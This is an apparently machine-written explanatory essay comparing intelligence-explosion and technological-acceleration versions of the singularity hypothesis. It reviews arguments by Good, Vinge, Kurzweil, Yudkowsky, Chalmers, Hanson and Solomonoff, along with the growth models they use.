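# Is a singularity about intelligence or about technology? Intelligence explosion and technological acceleration compared

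## What is said to grow in a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when progress becomes so fast that human life afterwards bears little resemblance to life before. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s but haven't agreed on what is progressing. Some mean a runaway rise in machine intelligence, while others mean faster progress in technology as a whole, whether people or machines do the inventing. According to the glossary of AISafety.info, an introductory site about advanced AI safety, people have used the term inconsistently, and researchers who work on aligning AI systems with human intentions no longer use it much.

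The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no finite value. Kurzweil (2005) gives the example of y = 1/x in *The Singularity Is Near*, where y grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where in theory density becomes infinite. Forecasters then applied it to history, some more literally than others.

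In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a three-part form from Ammon Eden and colleagues (2012) that helps distinguish versions of the hypothesis. Proponents name a quantity, claim that it will undergo accelerating growth, and claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version Thorstad criticizes, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. He sets aside some economic claims, which he calls weaker and still highly contentious, but worth serious consideration. So even if his criticism succeeds, it counts against only one version of the hypothesis.

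### The founding statements

The oldest statement that later authors quote is a sentence in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician, who died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The growing quantity here is technology, perhaps together with ways of living. Ulam mentions no thinking machines, date or mechanism. The sentence is also his paraphrase, written after von Neumann's death, and appears next to von Neumann's remark that people might one day lose interest in science altogether. It is therefore weak support for any particular theory. Kurzweil, for instance, reads it as an observation that human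 progress is exponential, but Ulam wrote only that progress was accelerating, and progress can accelerate without being exponential.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all those that came after the first. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Thorstad credits this passage with bringing the idea to philosophers. In Good's argument, machine intelligence grows because the machines being improved also do the improving. His premises do not settle how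 much better each new machine would be, or how long it would take to design. Whether the process is an explosion or a slow climb depends on both, and most of the later dispute is about them.

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge brought the two ideas together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He opened with the acceleration of technological progress, then said that the coming change would be caused by creating entities with greater than human intelligence. He argued that progress will be much faster when such entities drive it, and that it may well include making still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. In this account, intelligence comes first and technology follows from it. Vinge thought that von Neumann had still been thinking of "normal progress". He called superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, without which people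 would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

Vinge also sketched that lesser future. Hardware becomes very powerful, but nobody automates the increasingly complex work of designing it, performance curves level off, and nothing "wakes up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. The case helps separate the two quantities because technology advances a long way without machine intelligence taking off.

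Vinge's account of what grows, however, is broader than Good's. He lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is clearly the machine Good described. In the second, a large group of people and their equipment becomes intelligent, which is close to what others would call the capacity of a society.

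Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, returned to technology as the thing that grows. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) defines the Singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He argues that technology is an evolutionary process in which people use the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so the rate of progress rises. When one technical approach is exhausted, inventors switch to another and growth continues. He presents technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with one acceleration running from the first cells to the World Wide Web.

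In his 2005 book, Kurzweil also expects machines to improve their own designs in an accelerating feedback cycle, which is very nearly Good's explosion. But he sees these machines as the next means of continuing an existing trend. When he considers the objection that progress cannot keep accelerating because humans would be unable to keep up, he answers that the shift from biological to nonbiological intelligence will allow the trend to continue. For Vinge, self-improving machines are a reason to abandon that trend as a guide, since he describes the Singularity as a point where our models must be discarded.

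Some writers treat the two ideas as one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, introduce "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This usage makes the link between intelligence and technology true by definition, but evidence is needed to show whether one brings the other.

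### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to sort out the confusion in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He identified three schools of thought and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up; the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
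| Event horizon | Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before. | Only a mind at least as smart can tell what a superhuman mind would do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology; once technology can produce smarter minds, those minds can produce smarter ones again. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent quickly reaches superintelligence. | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

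Yudkowsky writes that the three core claims support each other. He does not spell out how, but the connection is easy enough to reconstruct. If technology speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, people will be able to build or augment minds sooner. If they do, the makers of technology will themselves be improving, which adds another source of acceleration. And if minds smarter than ours then make the decisions, we can reasonably expect the results to look strange to us.

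The strong claims conflict with one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the observation that computer hardware has doubled in capacity roughly every two years) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about the year 2099. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because the forecaster is predicting what minds beyond his own will do. It also contradicts the strong claim about an intelligence explosion, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, far faster than a curve drawn from human engineering would predict. The strong intelligence-explosion and event-horizon claims also conflict, because predicting a quick ascent to superintelligence means predicting something about a period that Vinge's school, in its strong form, considers unpredictable. Kurzweil rejects that strong form because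 he thinks we have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity.

The threshold of "more than one further improvement" in the table comes from nuclear physics, and it determines whether self-improvement dies out or keeps growing. Suppose each improvement in a mind leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81, and the series dies out with a total of ten improvements. With 1.1 in place of 0.9, the series never dies out, and the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 new improvements. Feedback exists in both cases, which is all that Yudkowsky's core claim requires. His strong claim requires that each improvement still lead on average to more than one other as the easy improvements run out.

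The quantity said to grow also changes easily when people retell Yudkowsky's account of the schools. He attributes to the first school a claim about technological change in general. The wiki on LessWrong, a forum where his ideas have been influential, instead summarizes that school's claim as one about the rate of change of information technology, which is only one part of technology and a fast-moving one.

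### What each quantity could be counted in

Anyone who says that something will grow a thousandfold assumes that it can be measured. Intelligence is harder to measure than it seems, and the existing definitions lead to quite different measurements.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, so the natural measure is the number of activities at which the machine is ahead. That number can track a machine's approach to human level, but it cannot rise further once the machine is ahead at everything, which is when Good's explosion is supposed to begin.

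François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what was built into it, how much experience it has had and how difficult the generalisation is. Thorstad offers this as one way to quantify intelligence, perhaps measured by Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. By this definition, a system that has learned ten thousand skills through vast amounts of practice may be less intelligent than one that picks up a new skill from three examples. Growth in intelligence would then be measured by a test score, which has a maximum, so a system that already answers a tenth of the questions correctly can improve its score at most tenfold, however much its intelligence grows.

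Other writers measure the hardware that intelligence runs on. Kurzweil compares the growth of the mammalian brain, about one cubic inch every hundred thousand years in the most advanced species, with the computational capacity of computers, which he said was doubling roughly every year. He adds that neither brain size nor computer capacity alone determines intelligence. Calculations per second can be multiplied without limit, but the number may no longer measure intelligence. Thorstad mentions a claim that the intelligence of artificial agents grew by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years, and he reasonably asks for a sense of "intelligence" in which this is both true and useful to the argument. Growth by that factor is about twenty-five doublings, or one every two years for fifty years. This matches the pace of Moore's law, so the figure probably measures hardware rather than intelligence.

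Speed of thought is another candidate, but Vinge warned against relying on it. He called a mind that merely thinks faster than ours "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. A runaway rise in speed alone is a speed explosion, and it need not make any mind better at thinking. Speed and intelligence are easy to confuse. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and operating a thousand times faster, and says that one year would be like a millennium for them. He gets that figure from their speed alone, presumably because nobody knows how to quantify the effect of their greater intelligence.

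Technology is easier to measure than intelligence, but there are too many ways to measure it. Kurzweil describes technology as a process of creating ever more powerful tools with those from the previous round of innovation, and he uses at least two measures of its growth. One is the rate of "paradigm shift", or how often people change their fundamental technical approach, which in 2005 he estimated was doubling every decade. The other is the power of information technologies (their speed, capacity, bandwidth and performance for the price), which he estimated was doubling about every year. Over ten years, the first grows by a factor of two and the second by a factor of about a thousand. To measure computing, he prefers calculations per second per dollar to the number of transistors on a chip, because the price-based measure also reflects improvements in the design of the whole computer. This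 is a sensible measure of computers, but it could keep rising while houses, drugs and power stations hardly changed.

Economic output is the total value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. Statisticians measure it in money and adjust for price changes, for instance as gross domestic product in constant dollars per year. It has been measured for longer than the other quantities said to grow in a singularity, but its growth can have several causes. If a country doubles its workforce and its factories while keeping the same tools and methods, its output roughly doubles without any change in technology. Economists therefore often estimate technological progress indirectly, as the part of output growth that additional labour and capital cannot explain. Economic accounts reflect intelligence only through what intelligent people or machines produce.

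These quantities are also hard to separate. Vinge argued that every improvement in our ability to find and communicate information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence. On this view, a better search tool raises intelligence. Someone who uses the word only for what happens inside a single mind would say that technology had advanced instead, even if they agreed with Vinge on all the facts.

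### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Accelerating growth, the second part of the form, is also ambiguous, and Thorstad resolves the ambiguity by separating relative from absolute growth. Relative growth is the percentage change, so going from 1 unit to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. Absolute growth is the number of units added, so going from 1 to 2 is the same as going from 2 to 3. A quantity that grows exponentially gains the same percentage every year and therefore more units every year, so its growth accelerates in absolute terms but is constant in relative terms.

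The speed of exponential growth depends on the growth rate. A quantity growing at a rate g per year is multiplied by (1 + g)^t after t years. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years. If the quantity doubles every two years, the same rise takes about twenty years, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. For this reason, Thorstad observes that exponential growth, though it can be fast, is often too slow to be what people mean by an intelligence explosion.

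Exponential growth tends to surprise people. Kurzweil tells the story of the inventor of chess, who asked for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board he has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the last square he has 18 million trillion, though the rate of growth never changed. An exponential curve has no special point where growth takes off, although Kurzweil describes a "knee of the curve" where the trend becomes noticeable and then turns explosive. Where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the axes, so redrawing the chart can move the knee to any year.

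In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the percentage rate rises as the quantity rises. In the simplest case the percentage rate is proportional to the quantity Q, which gives the equation dQ/dt = kQ² and the solution Q = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is a fixed date. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes eight years, the next ones take four, two, one and so on, and the total never exceeds sixteen years. Infinitely many doublings fit into those sixteen years, and at the end of them the formula has no finite value, which is what mathematicians call a singularity.

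The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of machine intelligence, as Thorstad reports it, behaves in much this way, although the first doubling comes a little sooner than on the simplest curve with the same end date. The first doubling takes 7.5 months. The curve goes to infinity at month 18, and just before that, at 17.9 months, intelligence has already reached a thousand times its starting level. If it kept doubling every 7.5 months, the thousandfold rise would take about 75 months. For most of the first year, an observer could hardly tell the model's curve from this steady doubling, because people can measure intelligence only roughly. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic model must fail before its end date, and the important question is how far the quantity grows before then.

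Kurzweil's curves fall in between. He claims that information technologies grow "double" exponentially, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. Growth therefore accelerates even in relative terms, but the curve stays finite at every date. He writes that, mathematically, there is no discontinuity or rupture, and that growth only looks infinite from our limited standpoint. Because the function never breaks down, dating his Singularity requires judging when change has become fast enough to deserve the name.

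The size of the break in history, the third part of the form, determines how long the growth must last. Thorstad collects some of the targets that advocates have set for intelligence. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel ask for a level two to three orders of magnitude above the human one, and David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then level off in an S-shaped curve, so Thorstad insists that advocates must show why growth would continue all the way to these targets. Evidence that it is fast today does not show this. Technology has no human level to measure from. Kurzweil places the break where progress becomes too fast for people to follow, though he adds that people who merge with their machines will be able to follow much more of it.

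## The argument that intelligence is the right quantity

Intelligence is harder to count than technology or output, and the people who choose it as the quantity that matters mostly admit this. They choose it for its place in the chain of causes. In their view minds produce technology, so better minds would change the rate at which everything else improves. The argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence produces technology. Tools, medicines and computers exist because people were clever enough to invent them.
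2. Until now, technology has not been able to improve the brains that produce it.
3. Once technology can improve brains, or build better minds than brains, the loop closes: smarter minds design still smarter minds.
4. Past rates of technological change therefore do not predict later ones, because inventors with much the same brains produced all of them.

Yudkowsky develops this argument at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He points out that throughout known history the people making technological progress had essentially the same brain, about 1,250 cubic centimetres in volume and wired in the same general way. They could use the gains from farming, science and computing to invent more things, but not to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change the basic procedures by which those neurons work.

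The claim that nothing has yet improved the inventors is too strong. The economist Robin Hanson points out that intelligence is already growing through rising IQ scores, which gain about three points per decade (the Flynn effect), and through the development of culture. He thinks it would eventually reach any level without AI. The philosopher David Chalmers replies in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that this is too slow. Three centuries of the Flynn effect would add 90 points, which might lift people above today's most intelligent human but nowhere near as far above us as we are above mice. He thinks culture is perhaps more powerful but still not fast enough. So the loop has probably always existed in a weak form, and the argument depends on AI making it much stronger.

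Yudkowsky argues that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general speed-up of the economy or technology. His example of a speed-up is a model by Hanson in which software copies of human brains do the work and world output doubles within months. The model contains no mind smarter than any existing human, so we can't use it to learn whether such a mind would invent a smarter one.

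In Hanson's model, the economy grows by adding workers. Yudkowsky thinks that adding minds is the least valuable use of extra computing power. He argues that larger or faster minds would be worth more, and better-designed minds most of all, since no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. Hanson replied to a draft that he didn't think these factors were negligible, but that every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the omission would make Hanson's growth estimates too low, though he didn't claim to know by how much. The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that a large difference in the quality of minds can outweigh any difference in their number, but it is little evidence of how much a mind 10 percent better than ours would be worth.

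### How much each improvement returns

Closing the loop does not guarantee an explosion, because self-improvement dies out if each improvement leads on average to fewer than one more. Yudkowsky illustrates this threshold with the first artificial nuclear reactor to go critical, which Enrico Fermi ran at the University of Chicago in 1942.

A neutron that strikes a uranium atom can split it, and the splitting atom emits more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction fades, and if it is above one, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Fermi held the reaction down with a rod that absorbed neutrons, and had his team pull it out six inches at a time. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Then he ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and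 this time the number kept rising. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times, before the team shut the reactor down.

At that point k was only 1.0006, so a doubling took more than a thousand rounds of fission. It took as long as two minutes because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were late, coming from fission products that broke down some time after the atom had split. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the prompt neutrons, which an atom emits as it splits, had brought k to 1.0006 by themselves, each round would have produced the same growth, but the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster.

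The same two numbers matter for AI: how much further improvement each round produces and how long the round takes. An AI could improve quickly, like the reaction driven by prompt neutrons, if it only had to rewrite its own code or rent more servers. It would improve more slowly, as with the late neutrons, if it had to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration and says he is not arguing by analogy. Fermi knew enough about uranium to calculate that his pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for minds, so Yudkowsky settles for three broad scenarios.

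In the first, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that puts in w units of work gets back only the logarithm of w. With 1,000 units of work, it gets back about 6.9 (using natural logarithms). If it adds those 6.9 units to its original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.91, and further rounds add almost nothing. A million copies of John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one copy would. People would remain cheaper than AIs for most skilled mental work, and Moore's law would end partly because faster chips were not worth building.

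An "intelligence combustion" has k slightly above one. World output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as people reinvested their discoveries, and on this view switching from brains to silicon makes no fundamental difference. Any single AI contributes very little compared with an economy of more than seven billion people. AIs gradually take over mental work as they become cheaper, and the growth rate rises until output doubles in a month to a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

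He himself expects an "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above one and the rounds are short. He argues that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each improvement in hominid brains, and that an AI, unlike a person, could put its gains straight into more hardware and better algorithms. By the time the quick improvements ran out, it would be capable enough to invent new manufacturing methods and use them to build much faster processors. Technology would then advance very rapidly too, as a result of the rise in intelligence.

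Yudkowsky warns that these scenarios combine several variables, including what k multiplies, into one. In the combustion scenario, k describes the return to a whole economy, and the evidence for it is economic output. In the explosion scenario, k describes the return to one AI system, or a group of them, improving its own thinking. An AI could have a high k for its own software while the economy around it grew at nearly the old rate, at least for a time. So two people can agree on all the facts and still give different values of k because they are measuring different returns.

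### Why past rates might stop applying

Yudkowsky concludes that past technological change is a poor guide. Hanson disagrees, as does Kurzweil, who expects self-improving machines to continue the existing trend. When Yudkowsky first met Kurzweil, in about 2001, he asked why a chart of Moore's law showed the same trend continuing even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going.

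Yudkowsky instead thinks the pace of Moore's law depends on how hard the next chip is to design and how able the engineers are, so better or faster engineers should speed it up. He imagines minds that run a million times faster than ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and in about 21 hours they would do as much as a human could in the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. It would be odd to expect them to spend eighteen months on each new generation of chips just because human engineers did.

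Yudkowsky compares this with a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, but this was while the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the Federal Reserve gave up that aim to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect continued inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the underlying causes of behaviour, which stay the same when policy changes. Yudkowsky sees Moore's law as the same sort of surface regularity, one that depended on human engineers.

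Hanson prefers the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases. For example, people who recall when they finished their Christmas shopping last year predict this year's finish more accurately than people who plan the shopping in detail. Hanson therefore compares a future singularity with earlier jumps in the rate of growth, such as those that came with farming and industry, and distrusts new abstractions that nobody has tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replies that this method works when the new case resembles the old ones, and that nobody agrees which past cases a singularity resembles. Kurzweil would compare it with Moore's law, while one online commenter compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have all been wrong so far.

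Yudkowsky's argument works better against the old trend than in favour of a new one. If the engineers change, a trend that depended on them becomes unreliable, but growth might then speed up or slow down. To conclude that it would speed up, he must also assume that the work does not get harder as fast as the workers improve. He says it would be an unsupported coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to design just as AIs took over the research. That is fair, but difficulty could rise gradually without any coincidence, and a steep enough rise could cancel the gain from better workers. He also concedes that intelligence, which he usually defines as the ability to achieve specific goals efficiently across many fields, does not correspond very directly to most of what we can observe in history. Hanson's quantities are less fundamental, but people have measured them.

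### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) stated the central assumption more precisely. According to his proportionality thesis, increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. So if people can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build another that is 10 percent more intelligent again, and so on.

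If this holds, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as we are, which Chalmers suggests might count as superintelligence. If instead each gain is half the previous one (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above ours. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations.

He offers little evidence that such a type exists. He expects a 10 percent gain in ability to bring intellectual breakthroughs that make the next gain larger, and he supports this by comparing Turing with an average human. He says a relatively small difference in their ability to design things seems to be why one designed a computer and the other designed nothing of importance.

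Thorstad objects that this generalises from a single early case. In Turing's time researchers had not used up the easy ideas or run into shortages and bottlenecks, so high returns then do not show that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. This objection seems right. Chalmers later called the thesis the key issue and said that assessing it would require careful thought about what kinds of intelligence are possible. He was disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to a symposium on his article focused on it.

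Thorstad's other objection is that Chalmers moves without justification from intelligence to the ability to design. Turing was exceptionally good at designing computers, but many of his contemporaries, Thorstad writes, were more intelligent and much less capable of designing them. Thorstad gives no evidence for this, but a weaker claim would be enough. If equally intelligent people differ widely in what they can design, a rise in intelligence need not bring a proportionate rise in design ability.

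Chalmers had already answered this by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument needs only two mental capacities. The first must amplify itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more again. The second must be something people care about, and it must rise along with the first. He suggests programming ability for the first and some specific kind of reasoning for the second. If good programs can write better programs, and a large enough gain in programming always brings at least a small gain in reasoning, both will explode.

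Thorstad accepts that Chalmers may change the term, but points out that the Turing example then fails for other reasons. It is not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person. His achievements suggest that he was far better. Changing the term therefore fixes the argument's logic but leaves it without its only evidence.

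Chalmers also concedes part of the point about the unit. If programming ability can play the same role as intelligence, the argument requires only some capacity that feeds its own growth, and intelligence is just one candidate. He does not concede that technology as a whole is the right quantity, because the capacities he describes still belong to the systems that do the designing. But he can no longer assume that the explosion would spread to technology. He finds it more plausible that self-amplifying abilities would bring gains in science than in happiness, and he calls the extent of such connections an open question. If AI systems became vastly better at programming and no better at science, the self-amplifying capacity would explode with little effect on medicine or energy.

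A teacher in an audience at Berkeley showed Chalmers that the argument transfers easily to other abilities. Suppose we train a superteacher who is better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that it would. One teacher can be 10 percent better than another without producing pupils who are 10 percent better, and the limits of the brain may cause diminishing returns. He thinks defenders of the original argument can say that designing AI is different. They would have to show that it is, because the two arguments have the same form.

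The choice of scale is another difficulty. Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, shows that rescaling can also create an apparent explosion. Suppose that perfect chess scores 1, and that a program's score I rises steadily and reaches 1 on a certain date. If we measure the same program by 1/(1 − I), scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new measure goes to infinity on that date, although the program plays exactly as before. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. A steep curve on a chart of intelligence therefore means little unless the scale is tied to something else we can observe, such as what the machines are able to build.

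### The speed explosion

Chalmers has a fallback in case the returns to intelligence do diminish. A limited gain in intelligence, together with a large gain in speed, would still produce some of the effects of an explosion. The argument for a runaway gain in speed is separate, and rests on a simple sum. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of engineers' work, and that the engineers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The engineers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

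2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

Speed therefore grows hyperbolically, increasing without limit as the end of the four years approaches. Yudkowsky published a version of this argument in 1996, but Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky later marked it obsolete and stopped endorsing its reasoning from hardware trends.

Chalmers then combines the two explosions by supposing that each new machine is twice as fast as the last and 10 percent more intelligent. Both quantities pass every finite level within four years, but only because of the increasing speed. After ten generations, speed has risen by a factor of 1,024 and intelligence by a factor of only about 2.6. If each generation took two calendar years instead, the hundredfold rise in intelligence would take 98 years.

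The sum also stays finite only because the time for each doubling shrinks towards zero. If every generation of chips needed an extra six months of manufacturing that could not be shortened, the total time would have no limit and speed could never double more than twice a year. Chalmers and Hutter both accept that physical limits would eventually end the process even without such delays, though they think computers are still very far from those limits.

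Chalmers traces the speed argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote two equations for a world that already has machines with roughly human problem-solving ability:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending on AI, and A is a constant. Both c and x start at 1. As computing gets cheaper, the same spending buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper still. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years. If a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes between 21 and 22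 years.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, which he took as a sign that the equations break down near that date. He thought a hundredfold expansion within the 11 years was very likely. He also warned that computing had kept getting cheaper only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that expecting more of them to be discovered was faith based on past performance.

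Solomonoff's equations model the total research capacity of a community, c, and leave out the intelligence of the individual machines. That capacity would rise in the same way whether the money bought more machines or faster ones. In an afterthought, he added that a machine with several times one person's processing capacity should be more than several times as productive, because its parts could communicate far better than people do. That would be closer to a gain in intelligence, but he did not include it in the model.

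Hutter defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computing resources, and asks when it would also raise intelligence. He imagines a simulated world with intelligent inhabitants. If someone speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings together, the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. If only the inhabitants speed up, they have more time to think about each thing they observe, and should make better decisions until they have learned all they can from limited information. Some tasks also have a limit on how well they can be done, so a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly will not play better on a faster computer.

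In other cases extra speed is hard to tell apart from extra intelligence. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He considers such a being many levels beyond us, even if its methods of thinking are no better than theirs. He resolves the difficulty by separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms and stipulating which of them count as "intelligence".

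A speed explosion increases the amount of thinking that minds do in a year. If experiments and manufacturing kept pace, this could accelerate technology enormously without producing any mind smarter than its makers.

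## The argument that technology or total capacity is the right quantity

People can become far more capable without becoming smarter, and on the opposing view nearly all progress has happened this way. Progress, on this view, is growth in a society's total capacity, meaning everything its people can do with their knowledge, tools and organisations. Intelligence is one of many inputs, so greater intelligence would matter only as far as it raised the total. Hanson has defended this view at length, and others have reached it through different arguments, some much better than others.

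### Minds and cities

Hanson's best-known argument is a parody he wrote in 2010, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted. An estimate for 2006 valued the land around New York, without its buildings, at $28 trillion. That land would fit in a square 52 miles on a side, and the Earth has about 72,000 squares of roughly that size. New York's land is worth so much mainly because people expect to gain from dealing with the other people there. Anyone who could create the same expectation somewhere else could sell the land there for trillions.

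Hanson thinks that minds, like cities, work well mostly because a great many interdependent details are right, and that nobody knows enough to redesign them all at once. He illustrates this with an imagined "city-ularity", in which some very clever people discover a mathematical theory of cities. They use it to design a city where each improvement attracts more people, which makes the next improvement more profitable. They spend the profits on a better theory and a still better city, and eventually build a war machine that conquers everyone else. Hanson says nobody believes in this scenario because nobody expects such a theory of cities.

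Hanson drew a second parallel, between intelligence and "betterness", in his 2011 post "The Betterness Explosion". Nobody expects to find a single method that improves both a cup of tea and a car, even though we call both "better". A reader on his blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes him as saying that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is pretty much a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that such theories are unlikely to add great power. On this view, "intelligence" is a summary word for many abilities that people have to improve separately. The same reader objected that mental abilities might have a mechanism in common, whereas tea and cars do not.

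The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way that strength is. Both are loose words for many abilities. We can't say whether a boxer is stronger than a bodybuilder, but we can say that both are stronger than Alexander's grandmother, because the abilities tend to go together. The correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands is 0.76. Between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, it is 0.72.

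Hanson answers this in a later passage, which Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces. He suggests that many distinct modules in the brain contribute to each task, and that this explains why abilities correlate. As a made-up example, suppose each of the two tests draws equally on 25 independent modules, and 18 of those are common to both. The scores would then have a correlation of 18/25, or 0.72, even though raising them would mean improving 32 modules one at a time rather than increasing a general intelligence.

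Correlations among people therefore can't settle the matter. Changing one thing and seeing what else improves is more informative. Alexander points out that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. He credits the success of such models to computing power and training data, rather than to separate work on verbal and mathematical skill. He calls this the bitter lesson, a phrase from the computer scientist Richard Sutton: adding computing power and data works better than clever plans to program understanding into a machine. Improvement on both halves from the same inputs is much better evidence for a common mechanism than the figure of 0.72.

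In 2008 Hanson defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he found it plausible that AI systems learned slowly mainly for lack of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that nearly everything in Cyc was fake knowledge. Language models later succeeded without hand-coded knowledge, which favours Yudkowsky. But they had to learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so Hanson's broader point, that competence requires a lot of detailed knowledge, has held up better than Cyc.

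Chollet gives a mathematical reason to doubt general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and infers that intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem. Yudkowsky answers him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) with the example of predicting coin flips. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, no method can predict the next flip better than chance, even after a thousand heads in a row. But the real world has patterns, and some methods can learn more of them than others.

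A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is perfect for one particular biased coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip this chance of being heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

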